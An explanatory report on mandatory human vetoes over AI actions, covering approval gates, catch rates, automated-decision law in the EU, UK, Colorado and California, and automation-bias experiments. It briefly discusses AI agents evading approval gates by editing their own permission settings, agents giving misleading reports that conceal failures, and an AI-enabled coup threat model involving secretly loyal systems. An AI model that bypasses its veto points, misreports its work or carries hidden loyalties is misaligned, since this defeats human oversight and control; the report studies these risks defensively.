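# Mandatory Human Vetoes in AI Deployments

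## What a mandatory human veto is and what makes one work

A mandatory human veto is a rule or device that keeps an AI system from completing a step until a person authorizes it. The step might be deleting a company's database, cutting off a family's benefits because of a fraud score, or firing a missile. Lawmakers write such vetoes into statutes, software companies build them into products, and armed forces used them to guard nuclear weapons long before modern AI. The *veto point* is the place in the process where nothing can continue without the person.

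A human veto is mandatory when somebody other than the user, such as a legislature or an employer, decides whether it applies. Many AI products have a veto that is not mandatory, and one that the user can switch off is closer to a convenience. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reviews how developers build AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions such as running commands or making payments. It treats an agent's autonomy as a setting that the operator can change for each task and each tool.

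The most common form is sign-off, where an official, doctor or manager has to sign a decision before it takes effect. Approval prompts do the same for AI agents by showing the user a proposed action and waiting for a click. A two-person rule requires two authorized people each to act, so that one careless or corrupt person can't trigger the action alone. An interlock makes an action physically impossible until a set condition holds, and it is a human veto when only a person can meet that condition, for instance by turning a key. With a licence, a regulator authorizes a whole class of actions, such as the release of a new model, before any of them happens.

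### Approval gates and overrides

At an approval gate, the system stops and does not act unless a person approves. An override lets a person stop or reverse an action that goes ahead if nobody intervenes.

Engineers understood this well before AI agents existed. Shneiderman (2020) dates a ten-level scale of automation to Sheridan and Verplank in 1978, and *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014) gave aviation readers a nine-level version. At level 5, the computer carries out its recommendation "when and if the human approves". At level 6, it allows a limited time for a human veto and then acts on its own. A supervisor who doesn't respond therefore blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. The scale uses the word "veto" only for level 6, the weaker of the two.

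Aviation calls the two management by consent and management by exception. *Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they strongly preferred management by consent, most commonly for reasons of control. They leaned more toward management by exception when time pressure was high, workload was heavy or tasks were less critical. Low stakes are a decent reason to stop requiring consent, but being busy is a worse one because a busy person is also less likely to notice when to intervene.

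In March 2018, a human override failed to stop an Uber test car from killing a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver could have braked at any moment, but she was watching television on her phone, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions. An approval gate would not have been a realistic alternative, since overrides exist largely because some processes, like driving, cannot wait for a person to approve each step.

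Software developers combine the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises letting an agent read and search freely, putting a "soft gate" on recoverable actions (the agent proceeds, and the user is told and can undo the action), and keeping a "hard gate" for irreversible ones such as sending money. Only the hard gate is an approval gate. Sorting actions into these groups can be difficult. The guide treats sending an email as recoverable, for example, but a sent email often can't be taken back. Another pattern is escalation, where the agent runs by itself until a risk signal, such as low confidence or sensitive data, sends the proposed action to a human. Escalation depends on a reliable signal, and the EDPS warns that automated systems are often poor at recognizing the limits of their own abilities.

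Most public discussion uses the term "human in the loop" instead. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, gives the standard definitions. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only with a human command. On-the-loop weapons act while an operator supervises and can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons act with no human input. By these definitions, "in the loop" means an approval gate and "on the loop" means an override.

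The terms have no fixed meaning. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace them to three traditions: aviation, where the human prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes; and machine learning, where the human supplies feedback that improves the model. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) reverses the usual sense, using "human in the loop" for systems in which the AI drives the decisions and people step in selectively, and "AI in the loop" for systems in which humans keep the final say. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop while giving that human no veto over most of what the system does.

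In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), an Army lawyer, argues that the US Defense Department should drop the phrase altogether. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the loop means driving as a whole, but "on the loop" if it means only regulating speed and distance, even though the driver does the same things in either case. DiNapoli also objects that the label sets no minimum standard for what the human does, so a person who clicks without reading counts as much as one who investigates. This second objection also applies to "approval gate", since a system can wait for a person's approval without requiring the person to think about it.

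### What makes a veto work

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) defines a person's oversight of a system as effective if and only if the person has causal power over the system, adequate knowledge of the situation (epistemic access), self-control, and fitting intentions, meaning roughly that they want to do the job properly. These conditions all concern the overseer, but a veto also depends on the software and the employer, so a practical list is longer: no route around the veto point, independent information, enough time, competence, authority to refuse without penalty, and failing closed. Courts and regulators apply their own tests of when a review is meaningful, which partly overlap with this list.

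The easiest condition to get wrong is that the AI must have no way around the veto. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, asked how to find out whether a user called O'Hara could access a certain file. One must check O'Hara's own permissions, whether O'Hara can change those permissions, whether O'Hara can change who may change them, and so on. Similarly, if an AI agent has to ask before deleting files but can freely edit the settings file that lists which actions need approval, the veto works only as long as the agent leaves those settings alone.

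Independent information means that the reviewer can learn what is about to happen from a source other than the system under review. Mitchell and colleagues argue that a human in the loop helps only if that human "can independently see into the loop". They point to evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own behavior, including reports that conceal failures. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends showing the user what the agent wants to do, why, what will change and how to undo it. That is good advice, but if the agent writes all four answers, the user has only the agent's own account to judge. A list of changed files compiled by a separate program would be better evidence. Another safeguard, which the EDPS suggests for work that is not urgent, is to have reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's.

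The time a review needs varies widely. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a photograph shows a person driving, which takes a moment, with judging whether it shows a traffic offense, which takes longer. Time is tighter for overrides. Sheridan asked whether an air traffic controller, alerted by automation to a possible collision, would have time to drop an unrelated task, understand the situation, decide, and contact the aircraft. The EDPS followed its 2025 paper with a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which includes a maximum workload for each shift and a rule that people on oversight duty do nothing else. Few users of AI agents have such protections. They are usually trying to get their own work done, and approving too many prompts also causes fatigue.

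Competence depends partly on hiring, since someone without radiological training cannot usefully veto a reading of an MRI scan. Operators also lose competence over time. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation takes away the practice operators need to step in when it fails, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents are now doing this to their users. The EDPS therefore suggests occasionally testing operators without the system's help.

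A reviewer with all of this may still be afraid to say no. Poland's employment offices used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into categories of support, and advisers had formal authority to change its classifications. The EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or prohibited such changes because they feared scrutiny from above. Even without a prohibition, a sensible reviewer approves if refusing a sound proposal gets them into trouble but approving a bad one gets the vendor into trouble. The checklist addresses this with "stop-the-line" authority, a formal right to halt the whole system on suspicion without reprisal.

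Finally, a veto fails closed if a missing, broken or unanswered check blocks the action. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the equivalent for computer access, with access denied by default and rules listing the cases that permit it. They argued that when such a mechanism breaks, it tends to refuse a legitimate user, who complains, whereas a broken list of prohibitions allows something it should have blocked, possibly without anyone finding out. For AI agents, the test is what happens when the user does not answer in time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* allows three responses: ask again, stop gracefully, or "proceed with safe default". The last fails closed only if the default is to leave the proposed action undone.

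When a veto fails closed, work stops if the reviewer is ill, and an attacker can paralyze an organization just by keeping its reviewers away from their screens. In an aircraft or a power station, stopping may itself be dangerous. Failing closed also gives everyone an incentive to bypass the veto.

### Three reasons for having one

People usually justify a mandatory veto by saying that a human will catch the machine's errors. This is a weaker argument for deploying a bad system than it sounds, because the EDPS says that a system needing frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not be in production at all. The remaining systems make rare but serious errors, and there reviewers struggle most to stay attentive because almost every case is fine. A veto meant to catch errors should therefore be judged by how many errors the reviewer actually stops.

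Accountability is a separate reason for requiring a human veto. Human Rights Watch argued that if an autonomous weapon unlawfully kills civilians, none of the candidates for blame is satisfactory, whether the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer or the robot. If a person had to approve the strike, a court has somebody to question. But the organization can also easily make that person a scapegoat. The EDPS compares this to "pilot error", a verdict that often hides bad training, bad interfaces and commercial pressure. Blaming a reviewer is fair only if the reviewer had the knowledge and the power to refuse, so a veto that fails as a check mostly fails as a source of accountability too, although institutions like it because it still produces a signature.

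The remaining reason, which is unrelated to mistakes, is to ensure that neither an AI system nor a small group of people can do something drastic without the cooperation of others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research group Forethought. They start by observing that even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to administer, and workers to keep the economy running. Each of these people can refuse, and enough refusals can defeat an attempt to seize power. AI systems that can do these jobs would remove the need for their cooperation.

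Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could have military and government AI systems built to obey one person, under the cover of ordinary chains of command. Somebody inside an AI company could train systems with a secret loyalty that would pass inspection and might carry over into later systems they help build. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far ahead of everybody else's in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. Their proposed remedies include rules against AI systems assisting coups, audits for hidden loyalties, more transparency, and sharing powerful capabilities among several independent parties. Human Rights Watch had already warned in 2012 that a dictator with robots would not have to fear his troops turning on him.

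On this argument, a mandatory veto restores some of people's ability to refuse orders. A veto meant to catch errors needs a skilled reviewer, but one meant to stop a coup needs a reviewer whom the plotters do not control. Two expert officers who both owe their careers to the same general add little protection. The reviewer does have to recognize what the order is for, but authority to refuse and a process that cannot be bypassed matter more here than specialist knowledge.

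A few approval gates seem unlikely to protect against a coup as well as a whole army's reluctance used to. Even that protection was never guaranteed, since human soldiers have carried out a great many coups. It depended on numbers, because a plotter had to worry that any of thousands of people might refuse or talk. A handful of veto holders can be bribed, replaced or chosen for loyalty from the beginning. They could still make a quick and quiet seizure of power harder, particularly if they answer to different institutions.

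### Catch rate and override rate

Whether a reviewer stops errors has to be measured. The easiest number to collect is the *override rate*, the share of all the machine's outputs that the reviewer changes or rejects, rightly or wrongly, but it doesn't measure how many errors the reviewer stops. The *catch rate* is the share of harmful or wrong proposals that the reviewer stops. The EDPS lists error detection and override frequency as separate measures, and a small example shows why.

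Suppose an AI agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Reviewer A reads them all and rejects those 10. Reviewer B reads nothing and rejects 10 at random. B has a 1% chance of rejecting each harmful request, so B stops 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 harmful requests on average.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests rejected | 10 | 10 |
| Harmful requests stopped | 10 | 0.1 |
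| Harmless requests blocked | 0 | 9.9 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 1% |

Both approve 99% of requests. About nine times out of ten, B stops no harmful requests. B is rubber-stamping, meaning approving without a review that could have led to refusal, and the occasional random rejection disguises it. Rejecting more requests at random would not help much, because a random reviewer's catch rate equals, on average, the override rate. Rejecting half of all requests would, on average, stop half the harmful ones and also 495 harmless ones.

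An approval rate alone cannot show rubber-stamping. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have checked the recommendations and found them right that often, or they may have stopped checking. If the number of harmful requests is known, an override rate can set an upper limit on a reviewer's catch rate. For example, a reviewer who rejects 2 requests when 10 are harmful has a catch rate of at most 20%.

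Users may always approve a certain type of action because it is harmless or because they have stopped reading the requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that developers consider automatically allowing actions that users always approve. This saves time when the actions are harmless, but a system that learns from users who have stopped reading will remove the gates they were neglecting.

Planted test cases avoid this problem because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Airport security uses Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and then tells screeners whether they spotted them. For automated decisions, the EDPS recommends planting anomalies regularly and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, provided that the tests do not affect real people. If the tester adds 20 harmful requests to the queue, A rejects all 20,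 while B, still rejecting 1% at random, has only an 18% chance of rejecting even one.

Twenty is a small sample. A reviewer who catches 86% of harmful requests would catch all twenty about 5% of the time. The tester also needs to include known harmless cases, because otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Planted cases measure the catch rate only for harms that resemble them. If the fakes are cruder than what a capable agent might try, or common enough that reviewers start watching for them, the score will overstate how well the veto works.

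## What the law requires when AI helps decide about people

Most laws about automated decisions do not create a veto point. The European Union's main rule restricts decisions in which no human took part, so an organization can often avoid it by adding a human. Colorado's new law lets people ask for a human review, but only after they have lost the job or the loan. A few provisions, including two California statutes and one paragraph of the EU's AI Act, do require a person to make or confirm a decision before it takes effect.

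All of these laws depend on distinguishing a real review from a mere signature. European judges had to work out that distinction from the single word "solely". Lawmakers have since written longer definitions, and Colorado's regulators now list the evidence an employer can use to show that a manager really thought about a decision.

### The word "solely" in European law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing". The right covers decisions that have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, such as software refusing an online loan application. Organizations may still automate these decisions if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorizes it with safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a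 contract or consent, they must let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the outcome.

Article 22 would cover almost nothing if a clerk clicking "confirm" were enough to make a decision human. In their 2018 guidelines, Europe's data protection authorities warned organizations against fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Guidelines do not bind courts, though, and two rulings in 2023 did more to settle the matter.

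One case before the EU Court of Justice concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that gives lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused someone a loan because of a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its methods in general terms but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges worried about a gap in protection, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, had supposedly decided nothing.

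So having a human at the end of the process does not take a decision outside Article 22 if the score has effectively settled it. The court did not specify how much influence counts as "strongly". Influence is also different from whether anyone checked, since a lender could review every file carefully and still agree with an accurate score nearly every time.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the human review behind Uber's decision to cut off several drivers' accounts, which for a driver amounts to dismissal. Uber's software had flagged the drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that a specialist risk team had investigated each case and that two employees had to agree before it removed anyone. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found the human involvement to be little more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had given too little evidence of who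 the reviewers were and what they had done, and nobody had met with the drivers to hear their side.

The ruling is useful because Uber had the right procedure on paper. It had named a team and required two people to agree, but it lost because it could not show that either of them had done much. Two reviewers looking at the same fraud alert also may not amount to two separate checks. Relying on Article 22 can mean a long time without income from driving, since the drivers went to court in 2020 and won in 2023.

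### Britain moves the human to the appeal stage

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU. In February 2026 it replaced the article with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which Parliament had passed in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Article 22A puts the idea from the guidelines into the statute by defining a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

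The article doesn't define "meaningful". It only requires whoever is judging the question to consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling (the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behavior). Article 22D lets a government minister make regulations that declare particular arrangements meaningful or not. This could help, because a minister could rule out one-click approvals in benefits cases without waiting for a lawsuit, but a minister could also declare those approvals meaningful.

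Parliament loosened the underlying restriction at the same time. British organizations may now generally let software alone make significant decisions, provided they tell the person affected, let them respond, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restriction still applies mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. For other decisions, data protection law generally allows a British company to let software decide first and bring in a person only if somebody complains. Employment law may still protect a worker dismissed by software.

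In 2025, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights opened an inquiry into whether existing UK law adequately protects human rights as AI spreads, and it reported in September 2026. For automated decisions, much depends on whether a later appeal is a fair substitute for having a person judge the case beforehand. It probably is when someone is refused a store credit card. But if someone loses housing support and then their flat, reversing the decision two months later helps them much less. Appeals also help only the people who make them, and those with the least time, money or English are presumably the least likely to try.

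### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a separate law from the GDPR, starts with the product. It imposes duties on systems that it classes as high-risk, among them software for hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and deciding who gets public benefits. Article 14 requires the developer to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to do five things:

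- understand what the system can and cannot do, well enough to monitor it and notice when it misbehaves
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available information shows it to be wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

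The last two are abilities to override the system, so having an overseer who could have stepped in but never did doesn't breach Article 14. The others depend on the overseer's state of mind. A developer can display a warning about automation bias but can't make anyone less prone to it, and experiments are needed to find out whether awareness reduces the bias much.

Article 26 adds that deployers, the organizations that use a system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. Neither article has a rule on how much time these people get for each case. A benefits office could appoint a well-trained official with full power to overrule the software and then send that official 400 cases a day. A regulator could argue that oversight at that speed isn't effective, but would have to base the argument on general wording.

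One paragraph of Article 14 is much stricter than the rest and does require human approval before anyone acts. It covers remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces from a street camera with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. A deployer that acts after only one confirmation breaks the rule, even if the match is correct.

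The two-person requirement has large exceptions. It does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law, and police and border agencies are among the most likely users of the technology. Systems that only verify a person's claimed identity, such as passport gates, are also exempt. According to the act's preamble, both people may come from the same organization, one may be the operator of the system, and an automatic log of their separate checks can suffice. Such a log would record that two people clicked at different times, but not whether the second one looked at the face or only at the first one's answer.

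None of this is binding yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from December 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, including those for hiring, credit and biometric identification. It will apply from August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices and machinery. Until then, nobody can know how strictly courts and regulators will interpret "effectively".

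### Colorado presumes that the score mattered

Colorado will take a more demanding approach when the duties in Senate Bill 26-189 begin on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the act on May 14, 2026, replacing a 2024 AI law that had never taken effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the act covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential government services.

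Having a human in the process does not exempt a decision from this law. The act applies whenever an automated system's output "materially influences" a decision, meaning the output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. In *A view from DC*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) stresses that a tool counts even if it only guides or assists a human decision.

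A person who loses out in such a decision can ask for "meaningful human review" and reconsideration. According to the law firm Holland & Knight's (2026) summary of the act's definition, the reviewer must be trained for the task and have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence, have access to information about the system's inputs, limitations and main factors, and not default to the system's output. These requirements cover much of what makes any veto work, particularly authority, competence and information from a source other than the machine. The requirement not to default is the hardest to check from outside, because a reviewer who defaults to the output gives the same answer as one who agrees with it after careful thought.

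The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". This is a substantial limit, because a company that rejects 50,000 applicants a year by software can argue that it can't afford to have people reconsider them all, even though it probably bought the software to save that labor cost. PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the adopted rules set out when a company can decline a request. An August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, would have based reasonableness on seven factors, including the harm, whether it was reversible, the cost of the review and the supply of qualified reviewers. The draft put the burden of proof on the company and presumed a review to be reasonable where the person faced a severe and irreversible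 denial of a basic need, such as housing.

The state's attorney general adopted the rules on November 19, 2026. Matt Staney, who writes a newsletter on recruiting, quotes the central provisions in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*. The rules presume that a system's rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the outcome if the employer looked at it before or during the decision (Staney, 2026).

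The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence about the person who decided. The evidence can show, for example, that this person independently reviewed substantial information other than the score, had the authority and the time reasonably necessary to do so, and had expertise in the subject. It also helps the employer if the person decided against the system's output. The rules give the example of a hiring manager who reviews work samples, interviews each candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

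In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two standards for judging whether an AI output had influenced a decision. The first would have treated an output as influential unless its effect was trivial, but allowed the rebuttal that the decision maker had recorded an independent judgment before seeing the output. The second would have let an employer show that independent information had played a significantly larger role than the output. The adopted list resembles the second in emphasizing substantial information, authority and expertise, and it adds time, which neither proposal mentioned. Time is a sensible addition because an employer can measure it. However, a timestamped judgment made before the reviewer saw the score would be better evidence of independence than a file read afterward, because the score could not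 have influenced that judgment.

Businesses objected to the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce about the October draft, Crenshaw (2026) urged the state to narrow the presumption to the standard in the statute. The act expressly allows the department to write presumptions, so the disagreement is over how broad this one should be. The Chamber's complaint about enforcement is stronger. The attorney general promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw pointed out that the promise isn't binding and its terms are undefined.

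The presumption determines only whether the act covers a decision, so if an employer rebuts it, the act doesn't require the employer to offer the candidate a human review afterward. This gives Colorado employers a reason to do the careful review before the decision, when it can still prevent harm, even though the act doesn't require one then. The drawback is that once a manager has done and documented an independent review, the act no longer covers the score the manager also saw, however poor that score is. Other laws, including those against discrimination, still apply.

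Staney notes that Colorado's rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December, and that a court order has paused enforcement until two weeks after a judge rules on a challenge by the AI company xAI. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed.

### California holds some decisions back

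California's privacy regulations, which take effect on the same day as Colorado's act, cover only automated systems that substantially replace human decision-making. A system falls outside them if a human reviewer meets a test that Zweifel-Keegan sets out. The reviewer must understand the output and how to use it, weigh it with whatever else bears on the case, and have the power to decide differently as a result. An employer whose hiring manager also uses work samples and interviews, as in the Colorado example, would probably fall outside California's regulations. Colorado's act covers that employer by default, and the employer needs evidence to be exempt.

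Two California statutes go further and regulate the decision itself. Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers health insurers that use software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on those grounds. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may do that, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances.

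This is an approval gate that applies only to refusals. An insurer can let software approve a knee operation in a second, but a refusal has to wait for a doctor. This is a sensible use of doctors' scarce time if the aim is to protect patients, since a wrongful refusal hurts patients more than a wrongful approval does. The requirement also gives the insurer a financial reason to make the doctor's step as quick as possible. The act specifies what the doctor must consider but sets no minimum time, and an insurer's doctor can get through a refusal very quickly.

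California's Senate Bill 947, signed in September 2026, requires an independent investigation and bars employers from using an automated output they cannot corroborate. The corroboration rule is unusual because it sets a standard for the output as well as the reviewer. A manager with training, authority, plenty of time and a full explanation of a score still may not use it without outside evidence that it is right, whereas most of the laws above would allow this.

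A corroboration requirement will work better for some outputs than for others. If software reports that a driver missed nine deliveries, an investigator can look for the nine customers. There is nothing comparable to check for a prediction that the driver will probably quit by spring, so employers may find such predictions nearly impossible to use for these decisions, which is arguably a good result. The harder cases lie in between, and much will depend on how independent the investigation is. An employer might "corroborate" a low productivity score with activity logs from the same monitoring software, but both could contain the same error. An investigator looking for support will also usually find some, since almost anyone's record contains a few late arrivals.

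### A dismissal after one minute with a score

Suppose a manager sees on a dashboard that software has rated a warehouse worker 23 out of 100. The manager looks at the number for a minute, opens no other file, and dismisses the worker.

In an EU country, the argument under Article 22 would be about whether that minute counts as human involvement. The employer would point out that the manager had full authority to keep the worker on. The worker would cite the Uber ruling, because nobody investigated or asked for the worker's side, and SCHUFA, because the manager relied only on the score. The worker would probably win, and the employer would then need one of the exceptions. It would be hard to claim that automated dismissal is necessary for a contract, because managers have long dismissed people without it. Consent would not help much, because few workers can freely refuse their employer. But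 if the manager had spent twenty minutes with the attendance records and talked to the worker, Article 22 would probably not apply.

The worker has an easier start under Colorado's act. The presumption applies because the manager saw a score about the worker before deciding, and the employer has no independent review to rebut it with. The dismissal still takes effect, but the employer must send an explanation within 30 days. The worker can then request a human review, which the employer must confirm within 10 days and finish within 45. Staney reports that AI "may not assist" in this review. A worker who requests it on the day the explanation arrives could wait up to 75 days in all for an answer. The employer could try to refuse by arguing that the review isn't commercially reasonable, but that would be a weak excuse when the review concerns one person and a file that somebody should already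 have read.

California's SB 947 would require the employer to conduct an independent investigation, and a manager who looks at the score for a minute without opening a file would not have done one. If an investigation found nothing to support the score of 23, the employer could not use it. The employer could still dismiss the worker for another reason, and a manager determined to do so may well find one.

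Of these three laws, only California's requires the review to happen before the dismissal. The other two mostly help the worker contest the dismissal afterward. All three would let the manager dismiss the worker after a proper review, even if the review reached the wrong answer.

### Do these laws make bad systems respectable?

Ben Green thinks such laws can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies on how public bodies use algorithms. Some prohibited or restricted fully automated decisions, some stressed that officials keep their discretion, and some required human input to be "meaningful". Green argued that people seem unable to do the job these policies give them, a claim that experiments can test. He also argued that the policies legitimize flawed systems, an objection that would still matter if reviewers were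 somewhat better than he believed.

A welfare agency might buy a fraud score that is often wrong. When critics complain, the agency replies that a caseworker makes every final decision, which sounds reassuring, and keeps the score. If a family then loses its benefits by mistake, people focus on the caseworker who signed the decision rather than the agency that chose the software or the company that sold it. Without the promise of human oversight, the agency might have had to defend the score on its merits or drop it.

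Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that one is appropriate for that decision and present evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. This would shift the burden from the person using the system, where the older policies put it, to the people with the power to choose it.

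One reply is that the laws have improved since Green surveyed them. Many of those policies only called for a human to be involved. Colorado's act specifies what the reviewer must know and be able to do, and the state's regulators want evidence that reviewers have enough time and expertise and work independently. The Amsterdam court demanded proof of what Uber's reviewers did. California's corroboration rule can make an employer discard a bad output entirely, which consulting a caseworker would not achieve.

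This partly answers the objection, because it is now harder to pass off a signature as a review, at least where somebody enforces the rules. But Colorado's evidence concerns the conditions of a review, such as how long it took and what else the person read. A reviewer could satisfy every item and still catch few errors. An employer could test for this by planting cases with known answers, as the European Data Protection Supervisor recommends, which would be more informative than recording that the reviewer had enough time.

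The reply is weaker on legitimacy. Under Colorado's rules, a well-documented review can take a decision outside the act even if nobody has asked whether the score was worth buying. Article 27 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to Green's proposal. It requires public bodies and some private deployers, including those that use AI for credit scoring, to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, describe their human oversight and notify a regulator. But they don't need approval, and they don't have to show that their overseers catch mistakes.

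Green's full procedure would be slow, and the delay could do harm if officials make worse decisions without software in the meantime. Democratic approval of every company's hiring tool also looks unworkable. The demand for evidence is easier to defend and could apply to private employers as well as governments. An organization that plans to rely on human reviewers could test them on a few hundred past cases, some with known errors, before using the system in real decisions.

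## Experiments on how well people check a machine's output

For decades, researchers have tested human reviewers by giving them a machine's advice, making some of it deliberately wrong, and counting how often the reviewers follow it. The laws above mostly assume that a trained person with enough time and authority will notice a bad output, while Green argued that people can't do this reliably. The experiments are closer to Green's view, but people fail in more than one way. In one experiment, radiologists accepted most of the wrong suggestions they received. In another, bankers and hiring managers hardly followed the software but still discriminated as it did.

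### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes a 2023 study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. Each image came with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists thought the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

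| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the suggestion was right, so experience mattered mainly when it was wrong. Even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong in those cases. The table doesn't include unaided reading, so readers can't tell from it how much worse wrong suggestions were than no suggestion. The fake AI was wrong on 30% of the later images, a far higher error rate than a hospital should accept in a product, and this should have made its errors easier to notice. Because the experiment used no real AI, the result does not go out of date as AI improves.

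A smaller experiment from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a similar pattern with brain scans. Nine readers looked at 20 scans twice, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Experience seems to have completely protected the very experienced readers from the AI's errors, but nine readers are too few to confirm this.

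Reviewers can also overrule a machine that is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), a second reader checked mammograms after a first reader. Second readers missed cancer in 45 of 1,760 observations. In 13 of those 45, an AI acting as first reader had correctly flagged the cancer and the second reader dismissed it. The second reader knew about the AI in seven of these cases, and the researchers had concealed it in the other six, so knowing made no visible difference. A human veto over a machine's alarms can therefore be dangerous.

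### Hiring and lending with a discriminatory AI

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the kind of people that hiring and lending laws rely on, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The study, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, had each of them choose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock or decided how much of a loan to pay back, and the professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

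A third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favored men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers told this group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either one much. Even when the AI rated one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Most of them would have earned more by always following the AI's recommendation.

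This weak influence still changed who got picked. Professionals working alone favored women over men. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove the nationality bias.

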